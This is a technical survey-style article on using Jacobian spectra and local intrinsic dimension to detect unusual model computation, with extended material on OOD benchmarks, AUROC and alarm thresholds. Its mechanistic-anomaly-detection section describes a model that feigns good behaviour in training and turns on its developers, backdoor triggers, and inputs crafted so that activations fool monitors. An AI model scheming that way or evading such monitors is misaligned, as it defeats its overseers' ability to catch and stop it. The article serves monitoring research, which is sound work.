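# Jacobian Spectra and Local Intrinsic Dimension as Signals of Unusual Model Computation

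## What is being measured and what it is meant to reveal

Jacobian spectra and local intrinsic dimension both describe a neural network's geometry around a single input. A Jacobian spectrum describes how far, and in how many independent directions, the network's activations move when the input changes slightly. Local intrinsic dimension describes how many dimensions the network's representations fill near that input. Researchers are interested in both as warning signals because they guess that when a network reaches an answer in an unusual way, its local geometry may also be unusual, even if the answer looks normal.

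A network is a chain of functions, f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1, in which each layer transforms the previous layer's list of numbers, or vector, into another. In an image classifier, the chain begins with pixel values and ends with one score per class. The vector that an intermediate layer produces for a given input is that input's representation at that layer. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) gives a length of 4,096 numbers for representations in version 3 of DINO, a family of image models. In a language model, every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own vector at every layer. The last token's vector depends on the whole text so far, so researchers often use it to represent the prompt.

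### The Jacobian and its singular values

Take an input x and add a small vector ε to it. To a first approximation the output becomes

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + J(x)ε,

where J(x), the Jacobian, is a matrix with one row per output and one column per input. The entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative ∂f_i/∂x_j, the rate at which output i changes with input j. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) introduces the matrix in just this way: for small enough perturbations the higher-order terms hardly matter, and J alone governs how stable the prediction is. The "output" need not be the final answer. It can be the activations at any layer, and the "input" can be an earlier layer's activations. With text this second freedom is a necessity, since nobody can change a word by 0.01, but anyone can change the vector that represents it.

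The vectors ε of length 1 form a sphere, which J turns into an ellipsoid. The half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the singular values of J, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on. Each is the factor by which J stretches or shrinks a nudge along one input direction, and these directions are all perpendicular. The full list of singular values is the Jacobian spectrum. For a large network, the whole matrix is impractically big, so researchers usually estimate the largest singular values from a limited number of probes.

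Much of the older work summarizes the spectrum with one number, the Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F, whose square is the sum of the squared entries and also of the squared singular values. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) explains that if random Gaussian noise with variance ε is added to every input coordinate, the expected squared change in the output is about ε‖J‖_F². The norm therefore measures sensitivity averaged over directions, which can hide large differences between them.

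Suppose a network has three inputs and three outputs. At input A, its Jacobian has singular values 3, 0.1 and 0.1, and at input B all three are 1.734. The squares add up to 9.02 in both cases, so the two Jacobians have the same Frobenius norm and random noise disturbs the output equally at A and B. But at A, changing the input by 0.1 moves the output by 0.3 if the change is in the most sensitive direction and by only 0.01 if it is in either of the other two singular directions. At B, a change of the same size moves the output by about 0.17, whatever its direction.

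The stable rank captures this difference. It is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared largest singular value:

sr(J) = ‖J‖_F² / σ₁².

The stable rank is 9.02/9, or about 1, at A and 3 at B. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) shows that the stable rank of a nonzero matrix lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and that it equals the ordinary rank when all the nonzero singular values are the same. The ordinary rank, which counts nonzero singular values, is 3 at both points, so it doesn't distinguish them. A tiny change in a matrix can also alter its ordinary rank. A matrix with singular values 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on has full rank however large it is, yet its stable rank stays below 4/3.

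Multiplying J by ten increases its norm tenfold but leaves its stable rank unchanged, so a detector built on the stable rank alone would miss a uniform rise in sensitivity. This is why the whole spectrum, or at least its largest singular values, is of interest. The spectrum and the stable rank also depend on the units of the input. Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying by an invertible matrix can raise the stable rank to its maximum or lower it to its minimum, and rescaling each input feature separately is one such multiplication. Comparing spectra across differently preprocessed data therefore makes little sense.

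### Local intrinsic dimension

A Jacobian is a property of a function at a point, so computing it requires only the network and one input. Local intrinsic dimension (LID) is also defined at a point, but it is a property of a distribution, so it makes sense only relative to a population of other inputs.

Draw a ball of radius r around the point x, and let F(r) be the probability that a random draw from the distribution lands inside it. If the data near x lie along a curve, doubling a small radius doubles the length of curve inside the ball, and so roughly doubles F(r). If they lie on a surface, doubling the radius takes in four times the area and F(r) roughly quadruples. In general F(r) grows like a constant times r^m, and the exponent m is the dimension. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, give the formal version:

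LID(x) = lim r·F′(r)/F(r) as r → 0,

which returns m when F(r) = c·r^m. Photographs of a cup on a turntable, differing only in the angle, trace out a curve and have LID 1, no matter how many pixels each photograph contains. Vary the brightness of the lamp as well and they fill out a surface, with LID 2.

The constant c drops out of the formula. It reflects how crowded the neighbourhood is, so LID and density are different things. Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with an adversarial point and a normal one that each have 50 neighbours at the same average distance. Density measures cannot separate the two, but their estimated LIDs are 4.36 and 1.53. (Fractional values are common, because real data rarely spread evenly over a tidy surface.)

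As Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, the various mathematical notions of dimension all agree on smooth manifolds. A finite dataset has no intrinsic dimension of its own, because a single curve can always be drawn through all its points, however complicated the process that generated them. Only the set on which the underlying distribution is supported has one, so any LID reported for real activations is an estimate, with the errors that come from working with a sample. Ipsen and Saibaba use "intrinsic dimension" for a different quantity, a matrix's trace divided by its largest eigenvalue, which is related to the stable rank.

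### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The most ambitious use for these measurements is mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which aims to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. The idea comes from Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, November 2022), which describes joint work with Mark Xu. ELK (eliciting latent knowledge) is the problem of finding out what a model internally represents about the world when its output does not reveal it.

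In Christiano's example, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will record. On the training data, the predicted pictures show the diamond in place because it is in place. Then a robber swaps it for a fake or tampers with the cameras. A good model correctly predicts the same reassuring picture, so checking the output doesn't help. But the model now predicts that picture for a different reason, and the hope is that this change is detectable inside the model. The abstract version has a function f (the model together with some property of its output), a training set D on which f behaves normally, and a new input x*. The task is to work out how much of the gap between f(x*) and the average of f on D has the usual explanation, and how much has a new one.

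Erik Jenner, who works on empirical versions of the problem, breaks a MAD task into a model, a distribution of trusted inputs on which the model's behaviour is assumed to be normal, and a distribution of untrusted inputs that the detector must sort into normal and anomalous. The detector's builder may have seen untrusted inputs but not their labels, since labels would make the task ordinary supervised learning. Jenner acknowledges that "anomalous mechanism" has no generally accepted definition, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem.

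Besides tampering, Christiano mainly worries about a model that behaves well in training because good behaviour serves its own ends there, and then acts against its developers once it can get away with it. If the reasons behind its outputs change at that moment, a working detector might catch the change in time to shut the system down. MAD would also probably take fewer resources than full interpretability, because a detector only has to register that something is different, without anyone understanding what. The Alignment Research Center's later research overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, still includes MAD, though as an optional ingredient.

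Models that spontaneously scheme are hard to find, so experimenters mostly use stand-ins. A common one is the backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a model and that applies only when a trigger is present. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that can reach the same label, "airplane", by different computations, either because the picture has the features of an airplane or because somebody has pasted a small checkerboard into it.

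### Unusual inputs, wrong outputs and unusual mechanisms

A detector might go off because of an unusual input, a wrong output or an unusual mechanism. These can occur separately, but they often occur together, which makes it easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

A model can process an unusual input in its normal way. For example, a cartoon of a dog is out of distribution for a classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs. The classifier may well still answer "dog", relying on the ears and muzzle as it does with photographs. Christiano allowed from the start that a model might behave normally even on outliers.

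Almost any classifier also gets some ordinary inputs wrong, such as held-out images from the distribution it was trained on. A cat photographed from an awkward angle can have more of the usual dog features than cat features, and then the model's normal procedure gives the wrong label. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) treats finding such errors as a separate task. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which the model is correct, so a second network with different weights would have a different scope on the same data. Detecting novel inputs and predicting mistakes are easily confused, partly because researchers use the same scores for both, such as the probability of the top class, as *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes.

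One of Christiano's examples shows an unusual mechanism on its own. A language model is asked whether at least one of two statements is true. In all the trusted cases it answers "yes" because it takes the first statement to be true, and in a new case it answers "yes" because of the second. The question has the same form as before and the answer is correct. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, deliberately built models that come close to this case. The models answer properly when a name like Alice appears in the prompt and follow a faulty rule when a name like Bob does, and on some questions the faulty rule happens to give the right answer. This does not isolate the mechanism perfectly, because the names also differ and a detector could respond to those instead.

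*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cat-and-dog classifier that confidently mislabels an airplane because the airplane contains some feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. The input is unusual and the output is wrong, but the classifier may be using the same mechanism it uses for cats and dogs.

Aviation regulators make a similar distinction. According to Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, sets separate monitoring targets for a model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. They argue that a model can fail to find the runway features it ought to rely on even when the image is well within the conditions for which the system is approved and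 a group of models agrees on the answer. They call this "out-of-model-scope". The 2022 paper uses the same phrase differently, for inputs the model gets wrong.

### The hypothesis, and a score for testing it

Geometric detectors rest on the hypothesis that training shapes a network's response around familiar inputs, so unfamiliar computation should be detectable in the local geometry. The first part of this hypothesis has decent support. Novak and colleagues took a network that classified all its training images of handwritten digits correctly, and measured its sensitivity, using the Jacobian norm, along a closed path through three of those images. The points between the images are blends of digits that resemble nothing in the data. The norm was much lower near the real images than away from them.

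Recent work applies the idea to spectra. *EigenScore* (2025) studies diffusion models, image generators that learn by removing noise, and describes a spectrum that is compact on familiar images and inflates on unfamiliar ones. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) examines an intermediate layer instead of the final output because later layers may weaken or cancel an informative response. The reasoning for LID is slightly different. Ma and colleagues argue that an adversarial change can use all the dimensions of the input space, which pushes the point just off the surface where normal data lie. Its neighbours then come from several such surfaces, and the estimated dimension rises.

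All of that concerns unfamiliar inputs. Extending it to unfamiliar computation is an inference, and it could fail for a backdoored model. The attacker trained the model on examples with the trigger, so training has shaped the response around those inputs too, and it is not obvious why the geometry there should look untrained. Keenan and colleagues point out that an adversary can also craft inputs that cause harmful behaviour while producing activations that imitate normal ones, which is a problem for any method that examines activations.

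Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each case a score and flags the cases that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also flags more normal cases. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal cases flagged, over all thresholds. The area under it equals the probability that a random anomalous case scores above a random normal one, with ties counting half. For example, if three normal cases score 1, 2 and 4 and two anomalous ones score 3 and 5, the anomalous case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A value well below 0.5 means that the score carries information but tends to rank normal cases above anomalous ones, so a detector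 whose direction was fixed in advance would still perform badly.

The meaning of an AUROC depends on which cases were labelled anomalous. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it with pictures of dogs. A standard detector, which measures how far a representation lies from those of the training classes, reached an AUROC of 0.537. Training had never required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, so its representations of the two overlapped heavily. The detector clearly failed to spot unusual inputs. But if the labels had marked unusual mechanisms, not flagging a dog that the network processes exactly as it processes a cat might have been correct.

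## Choosing the reference data, the benchmark and the alarm threshold

A detector's AUROC depends on which inputs count as normal, which anomalies go into the test, and which data the detector's builder may use for tuning. These decisions can change the result more than the choice of detector does.

### Which inputs are normal

Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, point out that no detector is best against every possible distribution of anomalies. They therefore take on a narrower task, which is to find the region where normal inputs occur at all and flag everything outside it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, similarly define a distribution as OOD if some region contains nearly all of its probability and almost none of the normal distribution's. For example, pictures of cars are OOD relative to a dataset of animals.

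In practice nobody knows where these regions lie, so benchmark builders use labels instead. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) gives the usual rule for image classifiers, which is that an image is OOD only if it shows no object from any training class, even in the background.

This rule is about semantic shift, in which new classes appear. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different, as when cartoons replace photographs. Work on text often calls this background shift. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) separates semantic features, which correlate strongly with the label, from background features, which do not depend on it. Between film reviews on IMDB and book reviews on GoodReads, phrases of praise such as "best" stay roughly the same while the rest of the vocabulary changes, so a sentiment classifier faces a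 background shift. Semantic and background shifts often occur together. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts even adversarial perturbations as covariate shift.

As in the example of the dog cartoon, neither kind of shift necessarily changes the model's mechanism. A sentiment classifier, for instance, may well process book reviews exactly as it processes film reviews.

Researchers must choose whether a covariate-shifted input should set off the alarm. Zhang and colleagues say it should not, because a blurry dog is still a dog. They add three altered versions of ImageNet-1K (a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) to the normal test data, a setup they call full-spectrum detection. One version has corrupted images, one has other artistic styles and one has newly collected photographs. On the harder anomalies, the AUROC of most detectors fell by more than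 10%, and even the most stable method dropped from 0.729 to 0.662. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) instead uses a hand-selected set of new classes that avoids unnecessary changes in appearance. It found that many modern detectors respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift, and much of their apparent progress disappeared. Yet *MM++* (2026) treats the same three altered versions of ImageNet as anomalies, so flagging the blurry dog counts as a success there and as a false alarm in Zhang and colleagues' work.

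### What the detector needs

Most of the detectors in these comparisons are post-hoc: they leave a trained model unchanged and compute a score from it. The least demanding use only its outputs. A classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function converts the logits to probabilities. The standard baseline, maximum softmax probability (MSP), treats a low top probability as a sign of an anomaly. The free energy score combines all the logits f_k instead:

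F(x) = −log Σ_k exp f_k(x).

Scores like these can miss large differences in a classifier's features. The last layer of most classifiers multiplies a feature vector by a matrix to get the logits. If there are 512 features and 10 classes, the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing the logits. Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues show in *FEVER-OOD* that inputs whose features differ only along these directions have identical energy scores, however far apart the features are. They raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 0.922 to 0.948 by shrinking the space of such directions (the null space) and strengthening the last layer's weakest singular direction during training.

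With access to activations, a detector can register differences that the logits lose, but it then needs trusted data for comparison. The Mahalanobis method computes

d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

for every class c, where φ(x) is the input's feature vector, μ_c the average for the class and Σ the covariance within classes, and takes the smallest value as the anomaly score. This requires class labels as well as features. Nearest-neighbour methods keep the training representations themselves, which takes a lot of memory and, as Zhang and colleagues warn, creates a privacy risk. A simpler option comes from Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026), in *RangeAD*. They record the range of each neuron's activations on clean data and then count how many neurons leave their range on a new input. The method needs the model's weights and some clean data, but no anomalies.

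Jacobian-based detectors need either derivatives or permission to run the model many times on slightly altered inputs. A detector based on local intrinsic dimension needs a population of reference inputs, or a generative model trained on one. Javid and colleagues' method needs a diffusion model trained on normal images, which is a serious obstacle where such images are scarce.

The most demanding methods require examples of anomalies. In outlier exposure, the classifier also trains on OOD images and learns to be uncertain about them. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most of their semantic-shift tests but reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. They also trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third class meant to represent everything else. It recognised bottles and cans as foreign but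 had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. Someone trying to catch unforeseen misbehaviour in a model has a similar problem, since the available examples may not resemble it.

### The main benchmarks and the best scores

One popular benchmark uses four public image sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), SVHN (street photographs of house numbers) and CelebA (celebrity faces). Each set in turn serves as the normal data and is paired with each of the other three as anomalies, which makes twelve pairings. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is near-OOD because both show everyday objects, while faces against house numbers is far-OOD. In Javid and colleagues' 2026 comparison, their own detector has the best average AUROC among methods that use only unlabelled normal images, at 0.897. Scores vary widely between pairings. All three pairings with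 CelebA as normal data reach 1.000, but no detector exceeds 0.657 with CIFAR-100 as normal and CIFAR-10 as anomalous. Reversing those two roles gives a best score of 0.880.

The OpenOOD project set out to standardise the choice of test sets, which had varied from paper to paper. Its first version, from 2022, concentrated on small images and had the serious flaw that some of the OOD classes it supplied for training also appeared in its test. Version 1.5 separated these classes, expanded the ImageNet tests and compared about 40 methods. Its developers planned to add text and other image tasks in version 2. The scores below are the best that post-hoc methods achieved in version 1.5 with standard ResNet classifiers.

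| Normal data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Best AUROC (near / far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 0.906 / 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 0.811 / 0.829 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 0.782 / 0.957 |

For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues sorted the anomalies by content, counting other objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that, so they sorted its test sets by how well detectors performed on them. Near-OOD detection on ImageNet is therefore harder partly by definition.

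More recent scores on ImageNet are much higher, largely because classifiers have improved. In *Fi-ImageNet-1K*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on EVA02-L, a large image model. The next table gives the best result on each test set. "Missed" is the percentage of anomalies that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal images. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each set, and the second column shows how many contained an object from an ImageNet-1K class and so were not true anomalies.

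| Test set | Contain a normal class (%) | Missed (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 5.8 | 0.988 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 21.2 | 0.941 |
| Places | 59.5 | 25.3 | 0.946 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 33.1 | 0.927 |
| Species | 57.0 | 40.2 | 0.884 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1 | 48.2 | 0.833 |
| NINCO | removed by hand | 16.9 | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | removed by hand | 18.8 | 0.962 |
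| Fi-ImageNet-1K | removed by hand | 65.0 | 0.842 |

These figures are somewhat generous because they use the best of 21 detectors, chosen separately for each test. EVA02-L may also have learned many of the "unknown" classes by name, because it had trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that supplied the images for SSB-hard. The idea of an unseen class is even harder to apply to models trained on huge collections of web images and captions. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) still found widespread recognition failures when it tested 37 vision-language models and variants on concepts selected to be difficult.

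Text has no benchmark suite as widely shared as OpenOOD. Researchers mostly train a model on one dataset and treat others as anomalies. Li and colleagues used BART, a language model trained on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The anomalies came from SNLI and QNLI, two other sets of sentence pairs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of MultiNLI, the uncertainty-based methods also accepted more than 95% of SNLI and more than 92% of QNLI, which is about as many as a detector that accepted 95% of inputs at random. But SNLI has the same three labels as MultiNLI, so this is largely a background shift, and if the model processes both in the same way, a mechanistic detector has no unusual computation to detect. QNLI is a better example of an unfamiliar task because the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question.

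### Test sets with the wrong labels

The contamination in the table has two sources. Sometimes a whole category overlaps with a normal one. For example, Places has a category for hayfields, and ImageNet-1K has a class for hay. In other cases, a normal object happens to be in the picture, such as a plate beside a table knife.

Such contamination affects good models more than bad ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A strong classifier confidently recognised the pole, which is an ImageNet class, and this counted as a missed anomaly. A weaker classifier recognised nothing, and this counted as a correct alarm. On Species, more than 85% of the "anomalies" that a strong detector accepted as normal contained a normal object. When the researchers removed such images, the detectors' error rates fell, in some cases by more than half. The Mahalanobis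 method improved more than MSP on all four sets they compared, so contamination also distorts comparisons between methods.

Their replacement, NINCO, contains 5,879 images in 64 classes. The researchers looked at every image themselves and left out the doubtful ones. They argue that automatic filtering would not have worked, because a program able to do it would already have solved the detection problem. OpenOOD version 1.5 adopted NINCO but kept SSB-hard and Textures.

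The normal data are contaminated too, with images that belong to none of the classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined 2,597 images from the ImageNet-1K validation set that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any class. They found that 655 showed something outside all 1,000 classes, including a fish, the Denison barb, that was originally labelled as an electric ray. Other benchmarks count these images as normal, but they make up the hardest test in the table when used as anomalies.

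A further experiment suggests why the test is hard. Vision-language models can compare an image with written names, so the researchers gave a detector a list of things the image might show other than the normal classes. Detectors missed 58.6% of the anomalies on average when the list contained similar categories that a language model had proposed for each class, but only 13.8% when it contained the correct names. The representations held most of the information needed, but the detectors lacked a good description of the alternatives. Nobody has such a list for the ways a model's internal computation might go wrong.

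### Tuning on anomalies

Many detectors have settings to choose, and some have weights to fit. Early researchers often chose them using the same anomalies as in the final test. OpenOOD now provides separate validation anomalies from different classes. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, examined the effects of fitting the detector itself to anomalies. The usual safeguard is to fit on half the images in an OOD dataset and test on the other half. This shows that the detector has not memorised particular images, but it may still have learned to recognise the dataset.

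They compared this procedure with fitting the detector on every OOD dataset except the one being tested. For a linear detector on the full feature vector, leaving out the test dataset lowered the average AUROC from 0.989 to 0.917 on ImageNet and from 0.945 to 0.747 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result is worse than the 0.808 of a simple score that needs no fitting. Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's validation data made a difference of at most 0.0002 on either benchmark.

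The geometry is fairly simple. Let Δ_t be the displacement from the average normal representation to the average representation in OOD dataset t, measured relative to the spread of the data. Let θ_t be the angle between Δ_t and the average displacement of the other OOD datasets. The advantage gained from having seen dataset t is then

‖Δ_t‖ (1 − cos θ_t),

where the unit is the separation between normal and anomalous scores in standard deviations. If all anomalies lay in the same direction, the cosine would be 1 and there would be no unfair advantage. The more their directions differ, the less one dataset teaches about another. Across 274 combinations of classifier and representation on ImageNet, this formula had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured advantage.

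The kind of information available to the fit matters more than the number of parameters. Lee and Kang gave one detector an image's distances to all the classes in a fixed order, and another the same distances sorted by size, without showing which class was nearest. On ImageNet, the unfair advantage was 0.083 with the fixed order and 0.031 with the sorted one. Singular values are also sorted and contain no directions, so fitting a detector to a Jacobian spectrum might be safer than fitting one to raw activations, but these experiments do not test that.

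### Unstable rankings and the wrong question

Even without faulty labels or generous tuning, a method's success on one benchmark predicts little about its performance on another. ASH, which prunes and rescales activations, scored best among post-hoc methods in OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K comparison, but its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.753, against 0.880 for MSP. A nearest-neighbour method had the best post-hoc near-OOD score on CIFAR-10 but scored below MSP on ImageNet-1K.

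Seleznova and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Some detectors rely on normal data having a regular structure in the feature space and flag departures from it, while others flag symptoms such as low confidence. In the group's tests, the structural detectors tended to do best on models pretrained on broad data, and the symptom-based detectors ranked closer to the top on models trained from scratch. Most detectors based on spectra or local dimension also rely on some regular structure, so their results may depend just as much on how the model was trained.

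Li and colleagues make the more fundamental objection that detectors based on features or logits don't test whether an input came from a different distribution. Feature-based detectors measure how far a representation is from familiar ones, and logit-based detectors measure how uncertain the model is about the class. Many ImageNet photographs show several classes at once, so models are reasonably uncertain about them. When the researchers compared only these normal images with the anomalies in ImageNet-OOD, logit-based methods had an AUROC of about 0.6.

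To see how much of the error was unavoidable, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and anomalous images. The classifier still made mistakes on difficult datasets, even though it had information about the anomalies that no real detector would have. Its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95 even with features from the largest model, which was pretrained on internet-scale data. A larger part of the problem was that detectors could not identify which features were useful. When the researchers used the anomalies to select the most useful components, the Mahalanobis method gained more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the best components for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, which agrees with Lee and Kang's result.

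Estimating the probability density of normal data does not remove the difficulty, because a more accurate density model can be a worse detector. Suppose normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct model of the normal data is centred on 0, so it rates −2 and 2 as equally suspicious. A model wrongly centred far to the left would rate larger values as more suspicious across the range of the data, which is the best possible ranking for detecting these anomalies.

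Some of their evidence is weaker than the rest. They report that logit-based methods perform at chance on the "striped" category of Textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that images in this category often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. The scores above 0.96 on NINCO and ImageNet-OOD also show that a method can do well on carefully checked images even if it doesn't directly test whether an image is out-of-distribution. The objection mainly shows that such a method isn't guaranteed to do well on the next set.

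Checking for atypical representations may be the wrong way to tell where an input came from, but it is close to the right way to detect unusual computation in the model. A geometric signal's OOD score, good or poor, is therefore only weak evidence of how well it would work as a mechanistic anomaly detector. A fair test needs labels that mark the mechanism, which Johnston and colleagues' quirky datasets try to provide.

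### Setting the alarm

A detector in use needs a single threshold, but AUROC averages over all thresholds. Researchers therefore often also report FPR@95, the false-positive rate when the true-positive rate is 95%. Its meaning depends on which inputs are called positive. Zhang and colleagues call anomalies positive, so their threshold catches 95% of anomalies, and the FPR is the share of normal inputs that set off false alarms. Rozumnyi and colleagues call normal inputs positive. Their threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the FPR is the share of anomalies missed. The two numbers can differ greatly for the same detector.

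Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how many anomalies they catch at a given false-alarm rate. Suppose detector A scores half the anomalies above every normal input and cannot distinguish the other half from normal inputs, while detector B scores every anomaly above exactly 75% of normal inputs and below the rest. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but A can catch half the anomalies with no false alarms, whereas B catches nothing until it flags a quarter of all normal inputs. B would still have the better FPR@95 as Zhang and colleagues define it, at 25% against 90%, because A has to flag most normal inputs to catch 95% of the anomalies. In real results too, a higher AUROC can accompany more missed anomalies. The top AUROC is slightly higher on Fi-ImageNet-1K than on ImageNet-1K-OOD, 0.842 against 0.833, but the best detector misses 65.0% of the anomalies on Fi-ImageNet-1K and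 48.2% on ImageNet-1K-OOD.

Neither measure takes account of how rare anomalies are. Suppose 100,000 inputs arrive, 100 of them anomalous, and the detector catches 95% of anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones (5% of 99,900), so only about 2% of its alarms are correct. This share is the detector's precision. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1% and the detector still caught 95 anomalies, there would be about 100 false alarms and the precision would be about 49%. In general,

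precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of inputs that are anomalous, t the share of anomalies caught and f the false-alarm rate. For nine alarms in ten to be correct in this example, f would have to be about 0.01%. Raising the threshold to get there normally lowers t as well, so a detector with an excellent AUROC may catch very little at a tolerable number of alarms.

A builder who has no examples of anomalies can still choose f by scoring trusted inputs that were not used to fit the detector and setting the threshold at, say, the 99.9th percentile of their scores. Hinkamp and colleagues mention two alternatives. One is to flag as many inputs as the builder expects to be anomalous, which requires a guess at π. The other is to set a fixed rule, such as flagging an input when 10% of neurons are outside their normal range.

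Measuring a very low false-alarm rate accurately requires a large trusted set. The standard error of a measured rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n independent inputs. With 1,000 trusted inputs and a true rate of 0.1%, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, as large as the rate itself, and on average only one input exceeds the threshold. With 100,000 inputs, the standard error falls to about 0.01 percentage points. The measured rate applies only while new normal inputs resemble the trusted ones. If users start sending blurrier photographs or writing in a different style, false alarms may become more frequent even though the model is still working normally.

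## Measuring how a network responds to small changes in its input

Turning a Jacobian into an anomaly score requires choosing which two points in the network to differentiate between, how to compute the derivatives, and what to keep from the result. Researchers have made these choices differently, so one measure of "sensitivity" can rise where another falls.

### Which Jacobian to take

The obvious choice is the Jacobian from the input to the output. For a classifier, the output should usually be the logits instead of the probabilities. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the probabilities p is the Jacobian of the logits multiplied by the softmax function's own Jacobian,

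diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With two classes, the largest singular value of this factor is 0.5 when the classifier is undecided and only 0.02 when it gives one class a probability of 99%. The Jacobian of the probabilities therefore tends to be small wherever the classifier is confident, and a score based on it would largely duplicate the top softmax probability.

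Another common choice is the Jacobian from one layer to the next, J_l = ∂h_{l+1}/∂h_l, where h_l is the representation at layer l. It shows where in the network the response changes. Multiplying the Jacobians of consecutive layers gives the Jacobian across all of them. Researchers also use the Jacobians of single components, such as the denoiser in a diffusion model. But choosing the layer that works best on the test anomalies is a form of tuning on those anomalies, so the results may overstate how well the method detects new ones.

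### How to compute it

Standard machine-learning libraries compute exact derivatives by automatic differentiation. Forward mode takes a direction v in input space and returns the Jacobian-vector product Jv, using a small multiple of the compute needed to run the network once. If v has a 1 in the first place and zeros elsewhere, Jv is the first column of J, so computing the full matrix takes as many passes as there are inputs. Reverse mode takes a direction w in output space and returns wᵀJ, so it builds the matrix row by row. A CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 pixel values and 10 logits, so reverse mode computes J much faster, in 10 passes instead of 3,072.

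A layer-to-layer Jacobian in a language model relates two large vectors. Each token's vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so the Jacobian for a single token has nearly 17 million entries and takes 4,096 passes to compute. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, still computed exact Jacobians at every layer of three language models, on 1,000 text samples. That much computation is feasible for a study but hardly for a monitor that has to check every output. *HalluGuard* (2026), which scores the risk of hallucination (fluent but false output), treats exact Jacobians at every generation step as intractable for models with billions of parameters and instead uses a proxy that relies on upper bounds.

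Such bounds can be very loose. If no step stretches any change by a factor of more than 1.1, the bound for 100 steps is 1.1¹⁰⁰, about 13,800. The true factor comes close to this only if the largest change produced by each step points in the direction that the next step stretches most. Fernando and Guitchounts found that, at least between neighbouring layers, these directions are hardly more aligned than random ones would be.

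The Jacobian is even larger if all the tokens in a text can vary at once. This matters for attention, the component of a language model that passes information between tokens. With N tokens and D numbers per token, the Jacobian has N²D² entries. For 1,000 tokens of 1,000 numbers each, that is a trillion entries, or 4 terabytes at 4 bytes per entry.

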